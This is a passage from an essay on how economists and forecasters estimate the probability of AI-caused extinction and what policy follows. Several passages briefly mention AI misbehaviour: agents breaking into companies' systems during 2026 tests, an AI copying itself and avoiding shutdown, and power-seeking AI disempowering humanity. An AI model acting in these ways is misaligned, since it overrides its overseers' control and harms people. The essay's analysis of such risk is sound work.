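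Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but there are two indirect checks. If the evidence is good, informed people's estimates should converge as they share it. And if some people understand AI better than others, they should predict the next few years of AI more accurately, which might be a reason to trust their extinction estimates too.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. They answered 172 questions, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

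Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the results in AI as Normal Technology and consider the exercise the best of its kind. The AI experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them answered 1% or less. The $20,000 safety programme described earlier breaks even at a risk of 0.4%, so it is easily worth its cost at the experts' median but falls just short at the superforecasters'.

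The extremes were much further apart. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* combines the experts and superforecasters, leaves out seven people, and reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Participants spent months trying to persuade each other and could win money for doing so, but few changed their minds. This suggests they had little decisive evidence to share. It doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, since people can also ignore good arguments.

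The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that if everyone else is trying to find the right answer, the best way to match them is to look for it too. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction, where effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. The published medians also give future participants an easy target to match, so a narrower range of answers in a second tournament might only show that people had read the results of the first.

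### What the two sides still disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up by the same organisers, in which 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants held discussions over eight weeks in April and May 2023. All the concerned participants were specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them is not evidence of how opinion divides in general.

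The question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, which is a broader category than extinction. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused even these changes. One final median is 167 times the other, so if there is a right answer, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 13 or more.

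The institute found little sign that the groups had failed to listen to each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't. But on average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects and progress in most AI abilities mattered even less.

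Despite their different headline numbers, the groups made similar forecasts on some other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. They differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

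That agreement doesn't help a cost-benefit model that counts only people now alive. A catastrophe in 2450 would kill none of them, so only the disputed part matters for such a model.

The disagreement about timing came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did when humans spread. Both are reasonable observations about the past, but neither gives a probability for this century. Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is sensible, but it means that twenty people who give similar estimates may not have reached them independently.

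### Surveys that ask about something else

The tournament had few AI experts, while a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues reached 2,778 AI researchers. The survey's main question on the subject set no time limit and asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median estimate of 5%.

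In another version, respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome arising from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to happen that way than through AI advances of any kind. Different samples might explain part of the gap, but a more likely explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

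An economist cannot get one number even from the answers to a single version of the question. The mean was 16.2%, over three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A planner who thought each researcher equally likely to be right would use the mean, while one who thought the highest answers were careless would prefer the median. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that people who ignored the survey may have had different views from those who answered it.

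The effect of selection is clearest in a February 2026 poll taken at a summit on existential security, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely attend such summits. The 59 attendees polled gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular panel since the summer of 2025 that includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in which the panel considered an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 5%. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so an expert whose answers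 are consistent can't give extinction a higher probability.

| Group | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction | by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or disempowerment | no limit | 5% |
| Panel of experts, 2026 | death of more than 10% of people | by 2100 | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | extinction or disempowerment | by 2100 | 25% |

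These differences reflect both who answered and what they were asked, and the question can have a huge effect. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. The 2026 panel's experts gave only 0.3% by 2030, because they were asked about outcomes that kill hundreds of millions of people.

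News reports tend to leave out such distinctions. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people saw odds of 10%, 20% or more in September 2026, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned in a widely shared post. Around that time, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the same company, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes this as an example of a made-up number. His estimate is at least five times the 2% that the panel's experts gave to a less extreme disaster by 2050. Hubinger may know things that those experts don't, but his number alone doesn't show what they are.

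### Who was right about AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about benchmarks of AI progress. Three asked about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

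| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so less. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the two groups' probabilities. But the results are closely related, because the surprisingly fast improvement of language models explains most of them. If we count them as a single result, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

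The experts' lead may also come partly from optimism about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

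Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. This is a reason to prefer a panel's median to a prominent person's guess, although the median can't remove an error that most of the panel shares.

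Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with the extinction probabilities they gave. This is only weak evidence that short-term skill is irrelevant, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well and their topics ranged from AI to bioweapons and renewable energy. But the tournament's record gives an economist no reason to choose 3% over 0.38%.

Later AI forecasts show the same pattern as the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had come closer, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

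Accurate forecasts of the speed of AI progress matter for estimating extinction risk only if faster progress makes extinction more likely. The experts on the 2026 panel think it does. Their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. They reasoned that rapid progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt.

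A superforecaster who accepted that fivefold difference might raise their estimate from 0.38% to as much as 1.9%. That would justify the $20,000 programme but still be below the AI experts' 3%. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about how societies cope with dangerous technology, and the experts have no track record of judging that.

### Did estimates rise after the incidents of 2026?

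In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' computer systems during tests. These incidents were closer than another theoretical argument to the evidence the sceptics of 2023 had asked for. It would be useful to know whether similar sceptics now give higher estimates.

The panel's wave of questions about catastrophe closed in June, too early to show this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from the same people in April and May 2026. They were asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. The average rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters, and about three quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point. These answers also came before the incidents,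 and AI could be important without being deadly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a separate series of forecasts by AI models, which the institute started in September. On 10 September, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and a 12.3% chance by 2100. In the spring, the panel's experts had answered a similar question with 2% and 5%.

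The difference does not show the effect of the summer, because the first numbers come from people and the second from software. Also, nobody recorded what these four models would have forecast in May. The models' forecasts differed from one another too. For 2050, Claude Opus 5's was 1.5%, below the experts' median, and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. A rise in the same models' forecasts after a later incident would be better evidence of such an effect, if the institute did not change the models in the meantime.

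### Ten percent, 241 times

In November 2026, Kauk, a psychologist at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the main question from the 2023 survey. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers in the 2023 survey had varied five times as much.

The models learned from much of the same text, which may include the survey's question and its published results, so their estimates are not independent. The usual formula for the error of an average assumes independence. It would put the models' shared estimate of about 10% within roughly half a percentage point of the truth, which is not credible. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have written and may suggest a consensus that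 does not exist among humans.

We can test whether an answer is good evidence by asking if it would have been different had the facts been different. A model trained on the published surveys would probably answer about 10% whether the real risk were 0.1% or 50%, because people would have published the same surveys in both cases. Its answer therefore gives us little reason to raise or lower our own estimate.

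Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain if models are only repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical answer rose from 7.0% for models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text they process) to 13.2% for those that cost $16. Allowing models to reason for longer barely changed their estimates but raised the upper end of the ranges they gave. A more capable model might understand the danger better, or it might just have absorbed more writing by people who worry about it. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and seeing whether they still give similar answers. This would be a good test, but it would be hard to also remove every article that discusses the risk without giving a number.

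A better reason for the institute to take its four models seriously is that an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. But forecasting elections and prices well doesn't establish that AI models or superforecasters are skilled at judging extinction.

AI forecasters also have known weaknesses in two areas that a cost-benefit model depends on. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the institute tested them about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a crash is if a certain party wins. Evaluating a safety rule requires conditional estimates of the risk with and without the rule. AI forecasters also keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set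 of mathematics problems, that year, but it solved one.

Researchers can at least measure the first weakness. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. By doing this many times, they can learn the true effect of a decision and compare it with the forecaster's prediction. In the real world, a government sees only what happened under the policy it chose. Good results in Freeciv would show that a forecaster can reason about the effects of a choice, though in a world far simpler than ours.

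### How long it takes to catch an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that if one forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 1% and another puts it at one in a million, we can't use their past scores to decide whom to trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions each must answer before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score.

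The answer is about 100 million under the logarithmic rule described earlier and about a trillion under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

The numbers are so large because G is wrong about only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under the logarithmic rule, G scores about 0.0025 points worse than F on those questions on average, or 0.000025 points worse over all questions. Luck makes the score on a single question vary by about 0.3 points. Averaging reduces this variation only by the square root of the number of questions, so after 100 million questions it is still about 0.00003 points, roughly as large as the difference between F and G. Under the Brier score, that difference is only about 0.0000003 points, so detecting it takes far more questions.

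The calculation is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor conclude too much from it when they call such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable." One reason is that the calculation has F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their forecasts would be identical on 99% of them, so luck on those questions would cancel out, and F would need only about 100,000 questions under either rule. That is still far more than any forecaster answers, but it is a thousandth of the first figure and a ten-millionth of the second.

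The mix of questions matters more. With probabilities spread evenly, only one question in a million has a true probability below one in a million, so the test almost never includes the kind of event that Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about. Suppose we instead choose 1,000 independent events that each have a one-in-a-million chance, such as giant eruptions of 1,000 different volcanoes within a short period. G says 1% for every one. If G were right, the chance that none would happen is

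0.99^1000 = 0.00004.

The actual chance that none will happen is 99.9%. A thousand quiet volcanoes would therefore refute G, and about 300 would be enough to cast serious doubt on the forecasts.

Smaller exaggerations take more events to detect. About 3,000 events would all have to fail to occur to cast the same doubt on a constant forecast of 0.1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The tournament's 38 settled questions are far too few, but forecasters could build a suitable record by answering many questions about rare events, which AI models can do cheaply.

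Even people who estimate the probability of volcanic eruptions perfectly might estimate the probability of AI-caused extinction badly. They might avoid exaggerating the probability of an eruption because geologists have published how often eruptions happen, and no such figures exist for AI-caused extinction. The test could still identify people who say 1% whenever they mean "very unlikely", and an economist would have good reason to ignore their extinction estimates.

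### Multiplying six steps

Growiec and Prettner's four steps were only an illustration, but other analysts have used the same approach to make actual estimates. The best-known is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the probability that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. His six steps were that people can build the relevant kind of AI by then, that they have strong incentives to do so, that it is hard to make such systems safe, that some of them seek power in harmful ways, that their power-seeking grows until humanity loses control, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying his probabilities for these steps gave about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%.

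Others have combined many people's answers to such questions. They randomly draw one answer for each of the six steps, multiply them, and repeat this thousands of times. Most of the results are low, because one unlikely step makes the whole product small, and no other step can exceed 100% to make up for it. This can seem to show that we probably live in a world where the risk is small.

Suppose two people answer. The pessimist gives 90% for each of the six steps, which multiply to 53%, and the optimist gives 30% for each, which multiply to 0.07%. The average of these two results is 27%. If we instead draw each of the six answers at random from one person or the other, the average result is 4.7%, and about two thirds of the results are 2% or lower.

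Neither person believes 4.7%. The average fell because the method drew answers at random, combining the pessimist's answers to some steps with the optimist's answers to others. This treats each person's answers as unrelated, but one belief may explain all of them. For example, someone who expects AI to become vastly more capable than people will think it both harder to make safe and harder to stop.

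If the steps are unrelated, 4.7% is the right average. Even then, a government making a single decision should use the average rather than the 2% or less that most of the draws give. So the estimate depends heavily on how closely the steps are connected, and nobody has data on that either.

Splitting the problem into parts does help people decide what to study. The concerned and sceptical forecasters of 2023 disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and about whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. Researchers can already look for harmful goals in today's systems, but no safe experiment could show how hard it would be to kill everyone.

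## What policy follows if the probability is unknown?

If the critics are right that nobody can estimate the probability of AI-caused extinction well enough to use it in a model, a government still has to decide whether to restrict AI, pay for safety research or leave developers alone. Some people treat ignorance of the probability as a reason to go ahead, and others as a reason for more care. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make sense whatever the risk is.

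### Cowen's case for going ahead

The American economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead with AI in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He writes that most Americans alive today have known only physical safety and slow technological change, and that AI is about to end that calm. He argues that nobody who saw the first printing presses knew what would follow, and that people are no better at predicting the long-term effects of AI. Printing helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen would still choose it without hesitation.

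He responds to predictions of doom with "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He distrusts long arguments for the danger because he expects people to grow more pessimistic the longer they argue, since destruction is easier to describe than how a transformed society would hold together.

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because the present calm will end anyway and a country that holds back will face the same uncertainty, perhaps for no benefit. He argues that AI could bring immense benefits, help with other threats to humanity and prolong American leadership, while waiting might hand the lead to China. He saw no prospect of an international agreement. In March 2026 The Free Press published his article "How to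 Lose the AI Arms Race", whose summary warned that America's enemies would not slow down.

### Is Alexander's reply fair?

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander takes Cowen to be arguing that because we have no idea what AI will do, it will be fine. That doesn't follow. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, not knowing what would happen wouldn't reassure anyone.

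Alexander looks for a stronger version of Cowen's argument. Cowen might mean that no major invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the next one probably won't. Alexander counters with different past cases, saying that a more intelligent species has succeeded one of our ancestors about a dozen times, and the older species died out each time. Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance is about 1%. By that reasoning, people could make the starship safer just by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as to hand out gingerbread cookies for religious reasons.

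In his post, Cowen mistakenly treats extinction as one specific scenario, as the starship example shows. If 50 detailed scenarios in which AI kills everyone each have a 0.2% chance, and no two can both happen, their combined probability is 10%.

But Alexander doesn't quote the plane, the claim that the calm will end anyway or the remarks about China. He also leaves out that Cowen supports work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it. Cowen expects a great deal of harm from AI, though less harm than good. His main reason for going ahead, which Alexander doesn't discuss, is that restraint offers no safety. Alexander's reply is fair to Cowen's dismissal of extinction, but not to the rest of the argument.

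If nobody can foresee the futures AI might bring, Cowen can't foresee that the good will outweigh the bad, or that AI will remove more danger than it adds. The end of a calm period in history also doesn't make all choices equally risky. Suppose the extinction probability is 3% if America develops AI quickly and 1% if it goes slowly. Neither future is calm, but at $10 million per life, the difference is worth $200,000 per person. Cowen could reply that nobody knows these probabilities, but then he can't assume they are equal.

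Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* calls for a crash programme on alignment. It rejects both of the options that Cowen treats as the only ones, going ahead with AI or turning away from it. Aschenbrenner compares the choice to the pandemic. He argues that permanent lockdown and letting the virus spread were both untenable, and that it was better to produce vaccines as fast as possible while people wore masks and kept their distance.

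More recently, Cowen has challenged people who fear AI to make predictions that investors could use. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that the investment advice he has heard from them is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. That advice is consistent with their fears. Money is worthless after extinction, so someone who expects AI to transform the economy, and perhaps to kill everyone, should still buy the shares.

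### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from ignorance in his work on climate change. He argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that, other things being equal, the worst outcomes should count more when their probabilities are less certain.

His argument starts from the fact that people rarely see extreme outcomes, so they can't learn exactly how rare those outcomes are from any finite record. Suppose future economic growth follows a bell curve. If we knew the curve's width, the probability of an extreme collapse would shrink very fast as the collapse got worse. But we have to estimate the width from limited data, and the true curve may be wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a curve with "fat tails", on which probability falls much more slowly as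 outcomes get more extreme.

Money matters more to people as they get poorer. With a risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who has lost 90% of their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99%. Weitzman asked how much people would give up today to guarantee themselves one extra unit of consumption in the future. To find out, we multiply the value of an extra dollar in each possible future by that future's probability and add up the results. The probabilities below are invented to show the pattern.

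| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: product | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of today's | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | 0.01 | 0.01% | 100 |

With the thin tail, each further row would add less than the one before, and the total would settle at about 1.11. With the fat tail, each further row would add ten times as much, so the total would grow without limit. In what he called the dismal theorem, Weitzman proved that, under his assumptions about people's initial beliefs, the total has no limit for any finite amount of data unless something limits the loss.

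William Nordhaus uses a building code to illustrate what the dismal theorem implies for policy. Officials might ban houses within 100 metres of a fault after considering earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of occurring each year. As they consider rarer earthquakes, the safe distance usually approaches a limit. Under the dismal theorem, it would grow without limit, to 200 metres, then 400 metres, then a kilometre, so no distance would be the right one.

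### Why a limit on losses matters

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that Weitzman had raised an important point, but found that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of cases. In his fuller reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he wrote that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

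Nordhaus thought it unrealistic to treat the harm as unlimited. Suppose we could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might kill everyone. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay even if the chance of impact is one in 10^1,000,000. If it is extremely bad but finite, we should pay only if the chance is high enough. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each puts the loss at $80 quadrillion, so we should pay only if the chance of impact is above about 1 in 8,000.

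A ceiling on the loss keeps the total finite, however fat the tail is. If the value of an extra dollar in the table were capped at 10,000, the third row of the fat tail would add 1 instead of 100, the next row would add 0.1, and the total would settle at about 12.

Weitzman expected this reply and put a ceiling into his own model. The ceiling depends on how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, much as the value of a statistical life depends on what they would give up to reduce the risk of an ordinary death. The model's answer then depends on the ceiling. In one of his examples, a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance and counts as a loss of 1,000 times a person's current consumption, so people should give up 83% of their consumption to avoid it. By the same formula, they should give up 33% if the loss is 100 times consumption and 98% if it is 10,000 times. A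 figure of 100 is about right for one person's life, but Weitzman knew of no good way to choose a figure for civilisation.

Most of the AI models discussed so far already limit the possible loss, because they count only people now alive and give each life a finite value. The probability is unknown, but it can't exceed 100%. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should act on the average, about 5%, and the theorem gives them no reason to use a higher figure. The theorem becomes relevant again if the model also counts people who might live in the future, because nobody knows how many there will be.

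Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they wouldn't affect which policy is best, however much damage they would do. The same is true of the half of the extinction risk that spending can't remove in Jones's baseline.

Nordhaus's evidence about tails is less useful for estimating the risk of extinction. He examined ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods. The worst collapses were rare enough to keep the total expected loss finite at ordinary levels of risk aversion. But people survived all of these disasters, so the data can't show how likely extinction is.

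Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details. One is that analysts should not treat a small, imprecise probability as zero. Another is that they should ask what we already know that limits a particular danger. Weitzman worried less about genetically modified crops because evolution has already tried countless mutations, and less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit Earth. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, though his intuition in 2009 was that climate change was more serious. We have no comparable evidence to reassure us about advanced AI, so by his reasoning it belongs with climate change among the dangers that deserve more caution.

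### No second try

Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Economists mostly study mistakes that people can recover from, such as bad laws and recessions. Nobody can learn from extinction and try again, so Leigh treats uncertainty about its probability as a reason for *more* mitigation. He adds that official estimates could be too low because some dangers have not occurred to anyone yet, just as nobody worried about nuclear weapons a century ago.

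Leigh divides technology into dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Companies profit from building more powerful AI, but much of the benefit of safety research goes to their rivals and to later generations. He therefore expects markets to produce too little defence, and wants governments to slow the growth of dangerous capability, strengthen defences or do both.

Extinction can't be reversed, which is a good reason to keep options open while there is something to learn. A government that delays a dangerous system by a year can still allow it later. This supports measures that provide time or information. It doesn't show that every safety measure is worth its cost, and uncertainty about whether a measure works is a reason to spend less on it. But Leigh is right that unimagined dangers are a reason to raise an estimate of the probability of extinction.

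Leigh's evidence on how much to spend is weaker. He cites Jones's finding that people should spend more than 8% of GDP a year on safety even if they care only about themselves, but Jones's model appears to undercount the cost of that spending. Leigh also says that not every remote danger deserves an outsized response. Deciding which ones do requires some judgement of how likely they are. Pindyck, who compared cutting carbon emissions to buying insurance, made such judgements explicit by asking experts for probabilities.

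### Pascal's wager

If future people count, the stakes can be so large that even a tiny probability of extinction produces an enormous expected loss. Leigh mentions an estimate that future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. About 100 billion people have already lived, which implies 10^29 future people. A measure that lowered the extinction probability by one part in 10^20 would then save a billion lives on average, and would rank above a vaccine certain to save 900 million.

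In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an argument similar to Pascal's wager lies behind some people's conviction that extinction risk from AI should be society's top priority. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because an unbeliever risks an eternity in hell.

The usual reply to Pascal is that another god might punish people for believing in his. Similarly, a safety rule might delay an invention that would have saved humanity from something else. With 10^29 lives at stake, a one in 10^20 chance of that is also worth a billion lives in expectation. The decision then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either. Maximin has a similar problem when both options have a terrible worst case. Enormous stakes therefore don't reliably favour caution, because they can make the model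 useless for choosing between policies.

The Pascal objection does not apply to every argument for caution. A person who insures a house against a 1-in-300 chance of fire, for example, is not making Pascal's mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection. They accept that, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would justify drastic policies, but they reject those policies because they see no good evidence for the 1% figure.

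### Measures that suit a range of estimates

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor recommended measures that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also wanted policymakers to respond more readily to new evidence. They see a role for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contrasts public funding for defences with licences for developers, and the funding fits their 2024 recommendations better. For example, protecting hospitals from cyberattacks is useful whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI.

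This approach can win support from people who disagree about the danger. Cowen and Leigh draw opposite lessons from uncertainty, but both favour work on alignment, which also makes AI products more useful.

However, a measure can meet the condition about negligible risk only if its other benefits cover its cost. An official who applies the condition strictly therefore decides what to adopt as if the extinction probability were zero, which Weitzman warned against. The $20,000 programme that would halve the risk fails the condition if it has no other benefits. An official who believed the risk was 10% would have to reject it, even though by their own estimate it would be worth $500,000 per person.

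### Would restricting AI raise the risk?

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay challenges their claim that restrictions on AI would probably increase existential risk. The reader asks how they can be confident that a restriction raises the risk if nobody can estimate it.

If a restriction fails at its main purpose, for instance because developers move their work somewhere with weaker safeguards, it is harmful at any level of risk, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't need to know that level to oppose it. But many restrictions would reduce some dangers and increase others. Suppose a rule lowers the risk that AI kills everyone by 30%, but adds 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk from other causes by delaying defences against a pandemic. If the AI risk is 3%, the rule lowers the total risk by 0.8 percentage points. If the AI risk is 0.1%, the rule raises the total by 0.07 points.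 The rule lowers the total only if the AI risk is above about 0.33%.

So anyone who thinks such a rule would increase the total risk has to believe the risk from AI is fairly low, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify that kind of estimate. Supporters of the rule also need an estimate, because they can't show that it makes people safer without some reason to think the risk from AI is above 0.33%.

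### When the risk is high

The same reader also asks whether policies should be helpful if the risk is *high*. Consider two invented measures. A modest one costs $1,000 per person, prevents $1,500 of ordinary cybercrime and removes 5% of the extinction risk. A strict one costs $50,000 and removes 60% of the risk, but has no other benefits. With each life valued at $10 million, their net benefits per person are:

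| Extinction probability | Modest measure | Strict measure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $500 | −$50,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | −$44,000 |
| 1% | $5,500 | $10,000 |
| 10% | $50,500 | $550,000 |

The modest measure is worthwhile at every probability in the table, so it passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. But if the risk is 10%, the measure reduces it only to 9.5%, and a government that does nothing more gives up about $500,000 of benefit per person.

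Officials might instead choose the measure with the smaller maximum shortfall relative to the alternative. If the probability could be anything from zero to 10%, the largest shortfall is $499,500 for the modest measure and $50,500 for the strict one, so this rule favours the strict measure. If the highest credible probability is 1%, the modest measure's largest shortfall drops to $4,500 while the strict one's remains $50,500, so the rule favours the modest measure. As with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the choice depends on the highest probability considered credible.

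A government can avoid part of this problem by adopting the modest measure now and deciding in advance what evidence would make it add the strict one. For example, it might add the strict measure if testers found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Officials would have to agree on which evidence matters, but not on the probability of extinction by 2100.

That plan works only if the warning comes in time. Leigh observes that late action can still save people from many environmental harms, but is much less likely to save them from a catastrophe that moves faster than governments can respond. Officials who expect no warning have to decide now whether to adopt the strict measure. Once the modest measure is in place, the strict one breaks even at an extinction probability of about 0.9%, so they have to judge whether the risk is above or below that.

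## How governments have handled catastrophes without an agreed probability

Governments set budgets and rules for rare catastrophes long before anyone asked them to do so for AI. Asteroid impacts are among the easiest of these to forecast, so they are a good test of how far a sound probability settles decisions about budgets and rules.

### How often a large asteroid hits

To estimate how often large asteroids hit, astronomers start by counting smaller, more common impacts. Rocks about 4 metres wide enter the atmosphere roughly once a year, and rocks about 25 metres wide roughly once a century, so a rock six times as wide is about a hundred times as rare. If this pattern holds for larger objects, an asteroid 1 kilometre wide should hit about once in a million years.

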